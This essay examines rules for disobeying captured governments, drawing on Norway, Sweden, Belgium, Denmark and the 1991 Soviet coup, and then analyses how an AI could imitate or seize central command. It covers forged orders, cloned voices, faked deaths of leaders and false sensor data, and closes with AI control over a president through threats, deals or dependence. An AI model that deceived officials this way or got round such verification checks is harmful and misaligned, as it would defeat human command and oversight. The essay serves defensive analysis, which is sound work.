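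Eriksen skipped the warning shots. Two heavy shells set the German cruiser *Blücher* on fire, and two torpedoes then hit it. Between 600 and 1,000 people died when it sank. The sinking delayed the Germans long enough for the king, the government and the parliament to leave Oslo. The next day, an improvised Norwegian unit stopped German paratroopers coming to capture the king and his ministers.

Other officers held back. The fort at Måkerøy, further out, stayed in Norwegian hands until 14 April but never fired on the ships carrying German supplies past it. Its men said they could not be sure the ships were German. On the evening of 9 April Vidkun Quisling, the leader of Norway's small fascist party, had also tried to seize power by radio and called further resistance criminal. The title of Borgersrud's *Unngå å irritere fienden* (1981), "Avoid irritating the enemy", comes from another fortress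 commander's excuse for not firing.

A military commission set up in 1946 found Måkerøy's silence incomprehensible. Høiback thinks this verdict is too easy, because Måkerøy roughly followed pre-war policy, while Eriksen broke with it. Høiback seems right about the policy for the first morning, but by 14 April Norway was obviously at war.

### The directive of 10 June 1949

Norway's government settled the matter in a royal resolution two months after the country joined NATO. The directive tells military commanders what to do if somebody attacks Norway:

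1. They must mobilise and resist at once with everything they have, without waiting for further orders.
2. They must resist even if they are alone and the situation looks hopeless, and even if the enemy threatens to bomb towns in reprisal or does so.
3. They must go on fighting whatever instructions appear in the name of the king, the government or another superior authority, if an enemy has captured these or put them out of action in some other way.

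The armed forces hung the text on office walls, and Norwegians know it as "the poster on the wall". In 2018, Høiback described it as still in force.

The third point applies when the government has been captured. The king's captivity is enough to cancel his order, so an officer does not have to prove that anyone forced him to sign it. Atahualpa's generals had no such rule, and they obeyed a ruler they knew to be a prisoner. The second point covers another form of pressure, since a captor who cannot get a surrender from the king may try to get one from a local commander by threatening a town.

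The directive also resolves a conflict between a soldier's duties. Forsvaret's *Troskapsformaningen* reproduces the admonition of 1891, which tells Norwegian soldiers to be loyal to king and constitution and to obey their superiors. These duties are normally compatible, but they conflict if an enemy forces the king to order a surrender.

The poster's effect on officers' nerves may matter as much as its legal effect. General Otto Ruge, who took command of the Norwegian army on 10 April 1940, recalled men who broke down under the responsibility but would have coped well if given a clear order. He also knew of well-regarded officers whom an early, plain instruction had saved. The poster gives every officer that instruction years in advance, when no enemy can interfere with it.

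Høiback points out that Norwegians would have regarded such a rule as madness before 1940. Politicians had concluded from Belgium's experience in the First World War that a small country that resisted a great power suffered more and gained nothing. They worried that proud officers would drag the country into war. Occupation by Nazi Germany persuaded them that some fates were worse than fighting. The directive therefore rests on a political judgment that resistance is worth the suffering it brings, even when it looks hopeless, and a country that disagrees has no reason to copy it.

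### What Switzerland and Sweden told the public

On 18 April 1940, nine days after Germany attacked neutral Denmark and Norway, the Swiss government and its commander-in-chief, General Henri Guisan, issued instructions for soldiers who were off duty when a surprise attack came. If a report by radio, leaflet or other means cast doubt on the leadership's will to resist, soldiers were to treat it as an invention of enemy propaganda. *Nazi Propaganda*, a newspaper report sent from London two days later, described a German whispering campaign in Switzerland.

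Sweden has given its whole population a similar rule in its booklet *If War Comes*. The 2018 text, quoted in The Conversation's *Why Sweden's prepare for war leaflet is a waste of paper*, reads: "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war* lists editions from 1943, 1952, 1961 and 2018, and counts the current one as the fifth. Some researchers add brochures from 1983 and 1987.

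The current Swedish text keeps that wording almost unchanged. The English translation quoted in *In case of crisis or war*, an encyclopedia entry on the brochure, is looser. It says that Sweden will never surrender and that "any suggestion to the contrary" is false, a phrase that could cover a newspaper column as well as an order.

Sweden began sending just over five million copies of the brochure to households on 18 November 2024, according to *Ny broschyr Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024), a press release from the civil contingencies agency, MSB. The agency's follow-up survey, *Undersökning visar positivt mottagande av broschyren men också ökad oro*, found that 64 per cent of respondents had looked at the contents by January 2025. That is high for a government leaflet, but more than a third of the public had not seen the rule.

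| | Norway, 1949 | Switzerland, 1940 | Sweden, since 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Military commanders | Soldiers not yet on duty | Everyone |
| What it cancels | Instructions to stop fighting | Reports that the leadership may not resist | Reports that resistance is to end |
| When | During an attack, if the leadership is captive or out of action | During a surprise attack | During an attack |

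Under the Norwegian rule, a genuine order from a captured government to stop fighting has no force. Sweden and Switzerland instead tell people that any message to stop fighting is false, so nobody has to work out who sent it or whether that person was free. This wording also works against forgeries, such as the fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. But the statement may be untrue, because a real government can decide to stop fighting.

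A dictatorship can use the same device. A 1940 German police booklet, excerpted in the German Propaganda Archive's *Warning! Enemy Propaganda!* (1940), warned citizens that the enemy would try to break their will with leaflets, rumours and lies. Such a warning makes people less likely to believe news of defeat, whether it is true or false.

### Belgium, Denmark and Norway improvise

Several officials had to decide in 1940 whether to obey a leader in German hands, and had no rule written for the purpose.

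King Leopold III of Belgium commanded his army in person. On 25 May, with the Germans closing in, Prime Minister Hubert Pierlot and three other ministers urged him to leave with them and continue the war from abroad. He refused, and on 28 May the army surrendered on his authority. The ministers, by then in France, invoked the constitution's article on a king who is unable to reign, declared that Leopold was in the invader's power, and took over his functions. Pierlot announced by radio that officers and officials no longer owed the king obedience.

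This came too late to affect the army, which had little room left to fight in anyway. It had more effect outside German control, where the Belgian Congo stayed in the war and a government in London eventually spoke for Belgium. Even so, some ministers tried to open talks with the Germans after France collapsed in June, and Pierlot reached London only in October.

The dispute also lasted long after the war. Leopold stayed away until 1950 while Belgians argued over whether he had been a prisoner or had simply disagreed with his ministers. He won a referendum on his return but gave up the throne after riots. A rule set in advance might have spared Belgium some of this conflict, although it could not have settled whether surrendering was right.

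Denmark's king and government surrendered within hours of the German invasion on 9 April 1940 and stayed in office under occupation. Henrik Kauffmann, their envoy in Washington, announced that he would act for a free Denmark and would not follow orders given under German pressure. On 9 April 1941 he signed an agreement in the king's name that let the United States build bases in Greenland. The Danish government declared the agreement void, dismissed him and charged him with treason. The American government replied that the Danish government was acting under duress, and continued to treat Kauffmann as Denmark's representative.

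Kauffmann's disobedience worked because he was out of Germany's reach and a powerful host, the United States, was willing to recognise him. Recognising him also suited the United States, which wanted bases in Greenland. A foreign government that decides which envoy speaks for an occupied country will tend to choose the one who offers it what it wants. After the liberation in May 1945, the Danish parliament approved the agreement Kauffmann had signed, and the treason case against him lapsed.

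Norway is a clearer example. On 9 April 1940 its parliament, having escaped from Oslo, authorised the government to act for the country until parliament could meet again. In June the parliament's presiding officers, back in occupied Oslo and under German pressure, asked King Haakon VII to abdicate. He refused from London, saying that they had not decided freely. He could disregard their request partly because parliament, while still free, had given his government a mandate.

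### Soviet commanders in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials cut the telephone lines to the Crimean villa where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. They asked him to declare a state of emergency or hand power to his vice president, Gennady Yanayev. He refused, and the next morning they announced that he was ill and that Yanayev had taken over.

The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, both belonged to the group that held Gorbachev captive. Army and KGB officers therefore received orders from their normal superiors in the normal form, while Gorbachev was silent. A rule against obeying a prisoner would not have covered orders from Yazov, who was free and still in office.

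Boris Yeltsin, the recently elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, declared the committee's decisions unlawful and told officials not to carry them out. This gave officers who doubted the committee somebody else to obey. A few tank crews outside his headquarters changed sides, the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, argued for withdrawal, and officers of the KGB's assault unit refused to storm the building. Most commanders waited. Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow on 21 August, and the coup collapsed.

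Three portable terminals linked the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff to the nuclear command system. When the plotters cut Gorbachev's lines, the officers with his terminal also lost contact, and they later took it back to Moscow. For about three days the president could not take part in a launch decision, while Yazov held one of the other terminals. Accounts differ on whether the plotters could have given a valid launch order without Gorbachev.

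The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. If so, they made up a rule like Norway's during the crisis, and no one tested it. Perimeter would have offered no protection, because the general staff's links were working normally.

### Who decides that the government is captive

Norway's directive leaves this decision to each commander. The decision is easy if enemy soldiers have seized the king in public, but the directive's phrase "put out of action in some other way" is much harder to apply. It might cover a prime minister whose children an enemy has kidnapped, but an officer at a coastal fort would probably not know about the kidnapping.

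Denmark's surrender shows how hard it can be to distinguish a captured government from a threatened one. According to Høiback, the king and his ministers decided to surrender just before six in the morning, with fighting around the palace and against the advice of the army's commander, General William Prior. They were under severe threat but had not been captured. An officer who regarded every threatened government as captive could ignore almost any surrender, since governments seldom surrender without being threatened.

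Sweden's constitution bars both the parliament and the government from taking decisions on occupied territory. A captor who holds ministers in occupied Stockholm therefore cannot get a lawful decision from them, even if they appear to sign willingly. People far away can usually find out whether a city has fallen more easily than they can tell from a minister's voice whether he is speaking freely. But the rule does not cover blackmail, and it would not have applied to the Moscow plotters, because they had not occupied any territory.

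Another option is for a body that is still free to decide, as Belgium's ministers did. It can compare evidence and publish its reasons, so that subordinates do not each reach a different answer. But it may take days to meet. A sensible combination would let commanders keep fighting on their own judgment until a named body has escaped and met, and then follow its finding.

The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on what people do when they refuse. If a Norwegian company wrongly believes that the government is captive, it may fight for a few hours unnecessarily. Many people can die in that time, but the government can still correct the mistake. A nuclear commander should refuse by not firing, because nobody can recall a missile. A single rule to "carry on" would therefore be dangerous if it also applied to nuclear commanders.

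### How a lawful government could still end a war

The Norwegian directive cancels only the orders of leaders who are captive or out of action, so officers may still obey a free government's order to stop fighting. In 1940 the king and government sailed for Britain on 7 June, and the remaining forces on the mainland laid down their arms on 10 June. Officers could have obeyed that decision under the 1949 directive too, because it came from a free government that went on fighting from abroad.

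Sweden's brochure makes no such exception, but the constitution lets the government agree to an armistice, even without parliament's approval if waiting would endanger the country. Swedes who took the brochure literally would have to treat the announcement of an armistice as false. The government presumably expects people to notice that both sides have stopped shooting, but the units that most need the message may be hiding and cut off.

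Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, is an extreme example. His superiors had ordered him to keep fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang, and he dismissed leaflets and newspapers reporting Japan's 1945 defeat as tricks. He and his companions killed a number of islanders over the following years. He gave up only in 1974, when his former commanding officer travelled to the island and read him an order to stop.

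Japan's leaders expected trouble of this kind in 1945, so besides the emperor's broadcast, they sent princes of the imperial family to confirm the surrender to commanders overseas in person. A state with a rule like Sweden's could agree in peacetime how a real ceasefire order will arrive, for instance through two named envoys who must both come from free territory. An enemy would then have to capture the envoys as well. The state could keep these details secret even if the rule is public.

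Publishing the rule is meant to deter capture. An invader who knows that nobody will obey a captured prime minister gains less by capturing one, but also loses a reason to keep the prime minister alive. Pizarro had that reason to spare Atahualpa while Atahualpa's orders still brought in gold.

### Mutineers

An officer who dislikes a lawful order to stop fighting can claim that his leaders are no longer free. In Tokyo on the night of 14 August 1945, Major Kenji Hatanaka and other officers tried to prevent the emperor's surrender broadcast, believing that defeatist advisers had misled him. They killed the general commanding the Imperial Guards, used his seal on a false order, and occupied the palace grounds for several hours while they searched for the recording. They failed after senior officers learned that the order was forged.

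In July 1940, after a government speech that sounded like an accommodation with Germany, a group of Swiss officers secretly agreed to fight even if their own leaders gave in. Guisan found out and had them briefly detained, but let them continue their careers. He had to punish them for conspiring to disobey orders, although they had promised to do much the same as the April instructions required.

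The Norwegian directive limits the danger by applying only during an armed attack on Norway and permitting only resistance to the attacker. An officer cannot use it to arrest ministers or appoint new ones. Hatanaka's plan would have failed the second condition because he used force against his own side.

An officer still has to decide what counts as an attack. In January 1940 the Danish army command responded to a report of German troop movements by putting garrisons near the border on alert, without telling the defence minister. The report proved to be a misunderstanding. Eriksen did not know whose ships he was sinking, and Høiback asks how Norwegians would remember him if the ships had been British minelayers or a French squadron sheltering from a battle.

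Traitors inside the forces are another risk. According to Stortinget's *Granskingen av Forsvarets etterretningstjeneste*, a Norwegian parliamentary inquiry, the 1949 directive also dealt with "fifth columnists", people inside the country who secretly spy, plan sabotage or attempt assassinations for a foreign power. Commanders were to work with the police in peacetime to keep such people out of military areas. A committee led by General Follestad had done some of the preparatory work by studying how the armed forces, police and civil defence should divide their work. These precautions matter more when a state permits its officers to disobey orders, because a disloyal officer could abuse that permission.

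### Orders that look ordinary

An advance rule works well against orders to surrender because people recognise them at once, and a government has little innocent reason to give one in the first hours of an attack. Other harmful orders look normal because free governments give similar ones all the time. A captor could tell a regiment to move inland, send air defence radars for maintenance, replace a stubborn general or ask a ministry for its population register.

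An order to hold fire is especially hard to plan for. When German ships sailed past Middelgrundsfortet, the sea fort guarding Copenhagen, a ministerial ban on firing was in force. One lieutenant wanted to fire on them, but the fort's commander refused. The ban came from a free government that wanted to avoid provoking Germany, but a captor could issue the same ban, give the same reason, and achieve as much as he would with a surrender.

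Occupiers have good reason to keep government looking normal. Hitler's decree of 24 April 1940, printed in *Verordnungsblatt Norwegen* (1940), the German gazette for occupied Norway, kept existing Norwegian law in force as far as it was compatible with the occupation. A German commissioner could add new law by decree. A Norwegian clerk could therefore spend most of the day applying the same rules as before, and had to notice for himself when a task began to serve the occupier.

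On 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Danish police arrested Danish communists at German demand. The orders came from Denmark's own ministers through the officers' usual superiors, so a rule about false reports of surrender would not have helped the police. The communists' party was still legal, and the Danish parliament banned it two months later. Parliament's investigators later published papers on the arrests in a volume on the Justice Ministry under occupation (Folketinget 1950).

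A general policy of refusing suspicious orders works badly because it can block many more harmless orders than harmful ones. In an invented example, a captured ministry sends out 1,000 orders in a week, and the captor is behind ten of them. Officials correctly refuse 80 per cent of his orders and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the rest. They block eight harmful orders and about 50 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in seven is justified. Two harmful orders still get through, and the wrongful refusals disrupt ordinary work such as paying pensions.

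States can extend the idea a little by naming other orders to be frozen while the leadership is captive, such as those to dismiss senior commanders, hand over weapons, or release codes or population registers. These orders are fairly easy to recognise and can usually wait. Sweden's constitution also requires public bodies on occupied territory to act in the way that best serves the defence effort, and forbids them to force citizens to help the occupier in breach of international law. This general standard would cover far more than surrender, but each official would again have to judge the purpose of an order.

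## If an AI imitates central command

To move a regiment, a captor has to make a real minister give the order, while an imitator only has to send a message that the regiment's commander believes is from the minister. The real leaders can expose the fraud, but the commander may have acted by then.

An AI imitating central command can send false orders in the name of leaders who are alive and at work. It can also fake evidence that the leaders are dead, captured or out of reach, so that other people start using powers meant for a real loss of leadership. A false order has to pass whatever checks the recipient makes on its sender, but a faked loss may not have to pass any, because many emergency measures take effect when messages from the capital stop. An AI could combine the two by cutting off a general's communications, persuading him that the president is dead, and then calling him while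 posing as the president's successor.

People faked messages from leaders and official bodies before AI. Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, died in 2013, and the group hid his death for more than two years while issuing statements in his name. In September 2017, American military families in South Korea received false phone alerts ordering them to evacuate. AI makes such frauds cheaper, lets one attacker imitate many people at once, and can answer a suspicious recipient's questions.

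### How well listeners recognise a cloned voice

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on voices. The study used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States, each from recordings of the person's answers to just two prompts.

In one experiment, 304 listeners judged whether pairs of voice clips came from the same person. They did not know that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical listener always recognised this. When one clip was an artificial clone of the voice in the other, listeners still judged the speakers to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They seldom confused two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" to every pair.

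Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones.

Detection at these rates is useless for filtering orders. Suppose that one in every thousand calls from a minister is fake, and that an officer refuses every call that sounds artificial. With the accuracy found in the experiment, he would refuse about 326 genuine calls per thousand and catch an average of 0.6 fakes. Only about one refusal in 540 would be justified, so he would soon stop refusing calls.

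An aide who has worked with a minister for years may do better than these listeners, who heard strangers for about five seconds at a time. But the listeners in the second experiment knew they were looking for fakes, while a duty officer on a night shift usually isn't looking for them.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted speech and 77 per cent for unscripted speech, a result they call provisional. The voice clones repeated answers that real people had given, so the experiment did not test an AI that makes up its own answers during a call. Such an AI might give itself away by what it said, or it might answer convincingly.

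Later studies are no more encouraging. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones can sound as real as human voices, although the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings, which probably made the two harder to tell apart. Listeners also rated the artificial voices as more dominant, which would be an advantage in a forged order. In March 2026, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reported that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it. An hour of instruction for duty officers is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

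### Attempts on officials and armies

In June 2025 an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal in Marco Rubio's name and used AI to copy his voice and writing style. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. An official told reporters that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. But the messages still reached senior people on their phones, outside any channel where a government could have checked the sender.

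The best-known forged military order is a video of President Volodymyr Zelensky that hackers put on a Ukrainian news site on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. In it, a figure resembling Zelensky told soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fit the body poorly, the voice sounded wrong, and the order contradicted everything Zelensky had said since the invasion began. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelensky quickly posted a real one mocking the fake.

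Better software would have fixed the flaws in the video's head and voice, and an imitator could have chosen a more believable order, such as a local withdrawal. The warning and the denial would still have helped, but the denial worked only because Zelensky was free and online. If Russia had cut his communications that morning, soldiers would have had to judge the video without his denial.

American commanders now treat this as a current problem. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a warning in August from Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command. According to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, Bradley said his own headquarters had encountered AI hoaxes. Counterintelligence officials added that they have to doubt every source of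 data because anyone can now fake any digital trace.

None of this shows that an AI could fool a coded military channel. A missile crew checks the codes in a text message, and even a perfect copy of the president's voice would not supply them. Imitation by voice or video threatens the many orders given by ordinary phone or email, and the conversations with senior officials in which a president decides what to do.

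### What bears on the coded channels

An imitator could get past a code by stealing it, by breaking the mathematics that protects it, or by sending messages from inside a network that recipients trust.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network. The newer Astra model took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

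The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The simulated network was much smaller and tidier than a real one, and it resembled a company's network, not a military one. The result is therefore little evidence about nuclear command. It is more relevant to the office systems through which a ministry sends most of its instructions, because an intruder in a minister's real account does not need to imitate the minister's voice. Needing fifteen hours would also not stop an attacker who breaks in weeks before a crisis.

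The other announcement concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that these "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

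They did not name the affected methods and are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. The American government has been just as guarded. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies acknowledged an effect on "some cryptography currently in use" but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who could explain the findings are staying quiet.

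For an imitator, the most important missing detail is which kind of method is weak. A weakness in digital signatures would let a forger sign messages, and the Byzantine generals problem is manageable on the assumption that signatures can't be forged. An imitator would also benefit from a weakness in encryption, because it could read years of real orders and learn how a headquarters writes. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA warns adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later.

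There is some reassurance for military channels. Matishak and Martin note that none of the common methods the NSA told operators to remove is approved for national security systems, and that its guidance did not call them broken. The NSA also suggested a longer version of RSA, an established method, as a stopgap, so it probably did not think that version had failed. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Codes on a sealed paper card depend on keeping the card secret, so a mathematical discovery alone would not reveal them. How governments protect the codes while making and delivering them is mostly secret.

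The NSA did, however, tell the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a deadline for new purchases was only 30 days away, which explains part of the urgency. He also reports that Anthropic had just published separate research that slightly lowered its long-term confidence in two of the new standards, although it found no practical way to break them. A state that replaces its cryptography now may therefore have to replace it again. According to Otto, the American guidance gives ease of replacement as much weight as strength.

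### Faking the loss of a leadership

An imitator who fakes a president's death has to deceive people about an event they can often check. In early 2026, shortly after the United States attacked Iran, fake videos appeared online of the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* in flames. Collins (2026), in *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation*, describes how US Central Command answered that the missiles "didn't even come close". The videos could not deceive people for long, because the Navy was in touch with its ship. A president who can still appear in public can likewise disprove a false report of their death.

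A leader who appears in public may still fail to reassure people, though. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes what happened in Gabon when President Ali Bongo, who had been seriously ill, appeared in a video. Many people believed that AI had produced it, and soldiers attempted a coup soon afterwards, in January 2019. Later tests found the video genuine. The institute presents the suspicion as the cause of the coup attempt, but this is doubtful. The soldiers said on the radio that the speech had increased their doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, which his evident frailty would explain equally well. Either way, the genuine video failed to reassure people who already suspected that their president was gone.

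The institute also expects regimes to use AI to make a dead leader seem alive. North Korea could in principle hide Kim Jong Un's death this way for some time. If a foreign attack had killed him, an enemy could use the same deception to delay retaliation, because officers would still be waiting for his order.

A faked loss could do the most harm in nuclear warning. Warning centres rely on radar, satellites and other sensors, so a convincing video would not be enough. An attacker would have to alter the sensor data on its way to the people reading it, so that it showed missiles or explosions. Bradley warned of something similar, saying that the Pentagon has to protect its databases and intelligence systems from hostile AI agents that could change information unnoticed.

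Recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about systems that governments install themselves. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information as the United States modernises them. Scharre and Depp (2026) return in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation even if nobody means harm.

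An AI that cross-checks radar against satellite data might catch a crude forgery that a tired officer would miss. But if officers come to rely on the AI's summary, an attacker needs to corrupt only that summary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to re-examine its safeguards with AI in mind. Such a review could usefully include a test in which one team feeds false data to the warning staff and another tries to detect it.

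### How each measure fares

| Measure | Against false orders | Against a faked loss |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Little effect | Weak point while the real leader is out of contact |
| Devolved command | Limits how much one forgery can do | Weak point, especially for units that can fire |
| Pre-delegation | Little effect, and a false president could cancel it | The most dangerous weak point, along with a hasty dead hand |
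| Dead hand | No effect | Resists fake voices but not false sensor data |
| Sealed letters | No effect while orders still arrive | Fairly safe, because the commander can wait |
| Refusal rules | Strong help against forged surrenders | Weak point, because a false report of capture cancels real orders |

Succession does not help when the president is alive and somebody is forging his orders. A faked death could bring a successor forward too early. A designated survivor at a guarded site depends on a few communication links and a few advisers, so an imitator has fewer people to fool there than in Washington. A successor sworn in while the president is alive would not be president, but officers might obey him until the mistake was discovered. A successor is also easier to imitate than the president, whose voice most generals would recognise, because few would know the voice of, for example, the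 secretary of veterans affairs. Every successor therefore needs a way to prove his identity, and officers need to have practised checking it.

Devolved command gives a forger fewer messages to imitate, because units that follow standing instructions expect few. In Iran an imitator would have had to deceive 31 provincial commands separately, though an AI could call them all at once. The danger lies in plans that take effect when communication stops. An attacker who cut an American department's lines for long enough could trigger the transfer of its powers to a regional office. Two offices would then hold the same powers for a while, which is awkward but reversible, whereas a missile unit that opens fire when it loses contact can do irreversible harm.

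Ceasefires are particularly vulnerable to imitation. An imitator trying to prolong a war could send several false ceasefire orders to crews in hiding, so that once they had discovered the frauds, they would ignore the real order. The forgeries would not have to be very convincing, because the tactic depends on crews detecting them.

An attacker could exploit pre-delegation either to provoke retaliation or to prevent it. Under Eisenhower's instructions for the Atlantic, an attacker who blocked every communication link would have met one of the conditions for retaliation. Because the authority lapsed once the president could communicate again, someone imitating the president by telephone could also have stopped retaliation after a real attack, unless the commander asked for a code. An imitator could also deliberately cause the kind of shared false alarm that arose by chance in the earlier example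 with ten commanders.

The second check that protects a dead hand against accidents helps less against an opponent who knows the rule and deliberately fakes the explosions and cuts the links. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. They may be right, because an enemy has more reason to believe a threat that nobody can call off. But the more automatic the response is, the more an imitator gains by faking the signal. A fake telephone call could not have triggered Perimeter's sensors. North Korea's 2022 law, however, requires a strike if an attack merely endangers the command system, and a few false reports might convince an officer that this has happened.

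A British submarine commander is much harder to hurry. To make him open the letter, an imitator would have to silence every naval station and foreign broadcaster he might hear, or forge all their transmissions consistently, possibly for days.

Refusal rules are the best protection against a forged surrender. Swedes are supposed to treat any message that resistance has ended as false, so the quality of the forgery doesn't matter. Norway's rule depends on whether the government is captive, so a faked capture can lead people to disregard genuine orders. If an AI circulates a video of ministers under guard, the ministers can deny it, but captive ministers would issue the same denial. People need evidence from someone the captors couldn't control, such as an allied ambassador who has met the ministers and then left. Norway's rule limits the damage by permitting only continued resistance to an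 attack already under way.

### Calling back

The easiest defence against a false order is to contact the supposed sender by another route, using a number or frequency the recipient already has. This works well when the real leader answers. It is harder to use when nobody answers, because the recipient has to decide beforehand how to interpret silence.

To take invented figures, suppose an imitator has a 5 per cent chance of being able to answer on the second channel as well, and a 40 per cent chance of being able only to cut it. In the remaining 55 per cent of cases, the real leaders answer and deny the order. Suppose also that in a crisis the second channel is down for 30 per cent of genuine orders.

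| Rule | False orders that succeed | Genuine orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Act without calling back | 100% | 0% |
| Act unless the sender denies the order | 45% | 0% |
| Act only if the sender confirms it | 5% | 30% |

A state can choose a different rule for each kind of order. A rule that blocks 30 per cent of genuine orders would be tolerable for surrender or the first use of nuclear weapons, because leaders can repeat those orders and a delay rarely makes them impossible to carry out. The same rule would block far too many genuine orders to shoot down an approaching bomber.

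A president facing a missile attack may have ten minutes or less, and calling back to check an order takes a minute or two of that when the lines work. Hundreds of officers telephoning headquarters would also block the lines. The Soviet military tried to use its command rockets to get around officers' habit of telephoning headquarters. It would be better for the command centre to call the president back once, before it sends anything to the crews.

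### Meeting in person, waiting and judging

An AI can imitate a minister on a screen but not in person, so two people who know each other can confirm each other's identity by meeting. They can also agree on a private word for later calls. Meeting takes hours or days and exposes both of them to attack. That delay and risk are acceptable for a ceasefire, a change of commander or the transfer of a ministry's powers. Meeting is too slow for anything that has to happen within the hour, unless the two are already in the same building, which dispersal is meant to prevent.

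Waiting gives the real leaders time to discover a forgery and deny it. If denials take 20 minutes on average and arrive at random, the chance that one has come after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which gives:

- 22 per cent after 5 minutes
- 39 per cent after 10 minutes
- 78 per cent after 30 minutes
- 95 per cent after an hour.

Twenty minutes may be too low an estimate. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. Officials knew within minutes that it was wrong, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system, even though no enemy was interfering.

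Waiting is a very effective defence against imitation when a president's forces can survive a first strike, but it is nearly useless if he believes he has only ten minutes to respond. Hidden submarines and protected command posts give him more time. They cost far more than a rule about telephone calls, but they also protect against accidental false alarms. An imitator will claim that there is no time to wait. Officers cannot treat urgency as proof of fraud, since real attacks are urgent too, but they can demand stronger proof for any irreversible order.

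Software might shorten the wait. Barrington and colleagues write that forensic tools can outperform people at recognising artificial voices but usually work after a call has ended. Hidden marks in AI-generated speech would help only if every company that makes voice-generating tools added them, and a hostile state could use its own tools without them.

The remaining safeguard is a person who asks whether the order makes sense. That person needs a few minutes and some knowledge of the wider situation, so the safeguard works best near the top, where an adviser may have spoken to the president an hour earlier. A captain in an underground launch centre has neither the time nor the knowledge. False evidence can also mislead the person checking. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted a report of five incoming missiles partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. His reasoning is now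 public, so anyone designing a deception can fake a report of several hundred.

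## If an AI seizes central command

An officer who doubts a forged order can call headquarters, and somebody there will deny having sent it. If an AI controls headquarters, it will confirm the order when the officer calls, and the order will carry valid codes.

No AI has taken over a government's chain of command, so there is less evidence about this than about launch codes or lines of succession. The evidence comes from old conquests, arguments about how coups work, and current military plans.

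An AI might control the lawful leaders by threatening them, bargaining with them or making them dependent on its advice. It might instead control the system that carries their orders and the codes that make those orders valid. Or it might control that system and also do the work of the soldiers and officials who would otherwise receive the orders.

### Who still has to cooperate

An AI that controls only a president needs almost everyone else in the government to keep obeying him, just as Pizarro needed the Incas to keep obeying Atahualpa after he captured him. If the AI uses threats, people close to the president may notice that he has dropped a long-held policy without explanation, or that he avoids old friends. If it makes a deal with him instead, this is harder to detect, because he gains from the deal and will help hide it.

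A president's dependence on an AI may leave no visible sign. A president who follows its recommendations nearly every time is not a captive, and could truthfully say so. But if his intelligence summaries, forecasts and options all come from one system, that system can settle many decisions by leaving out an option, and there would still be good reasons for each decision. One partial test is to put the same questions to advisers who work without the AI and see whether its answers keep differing from theirs in the same direction. This requires the government to keep employing these advisers and giving them the facts.

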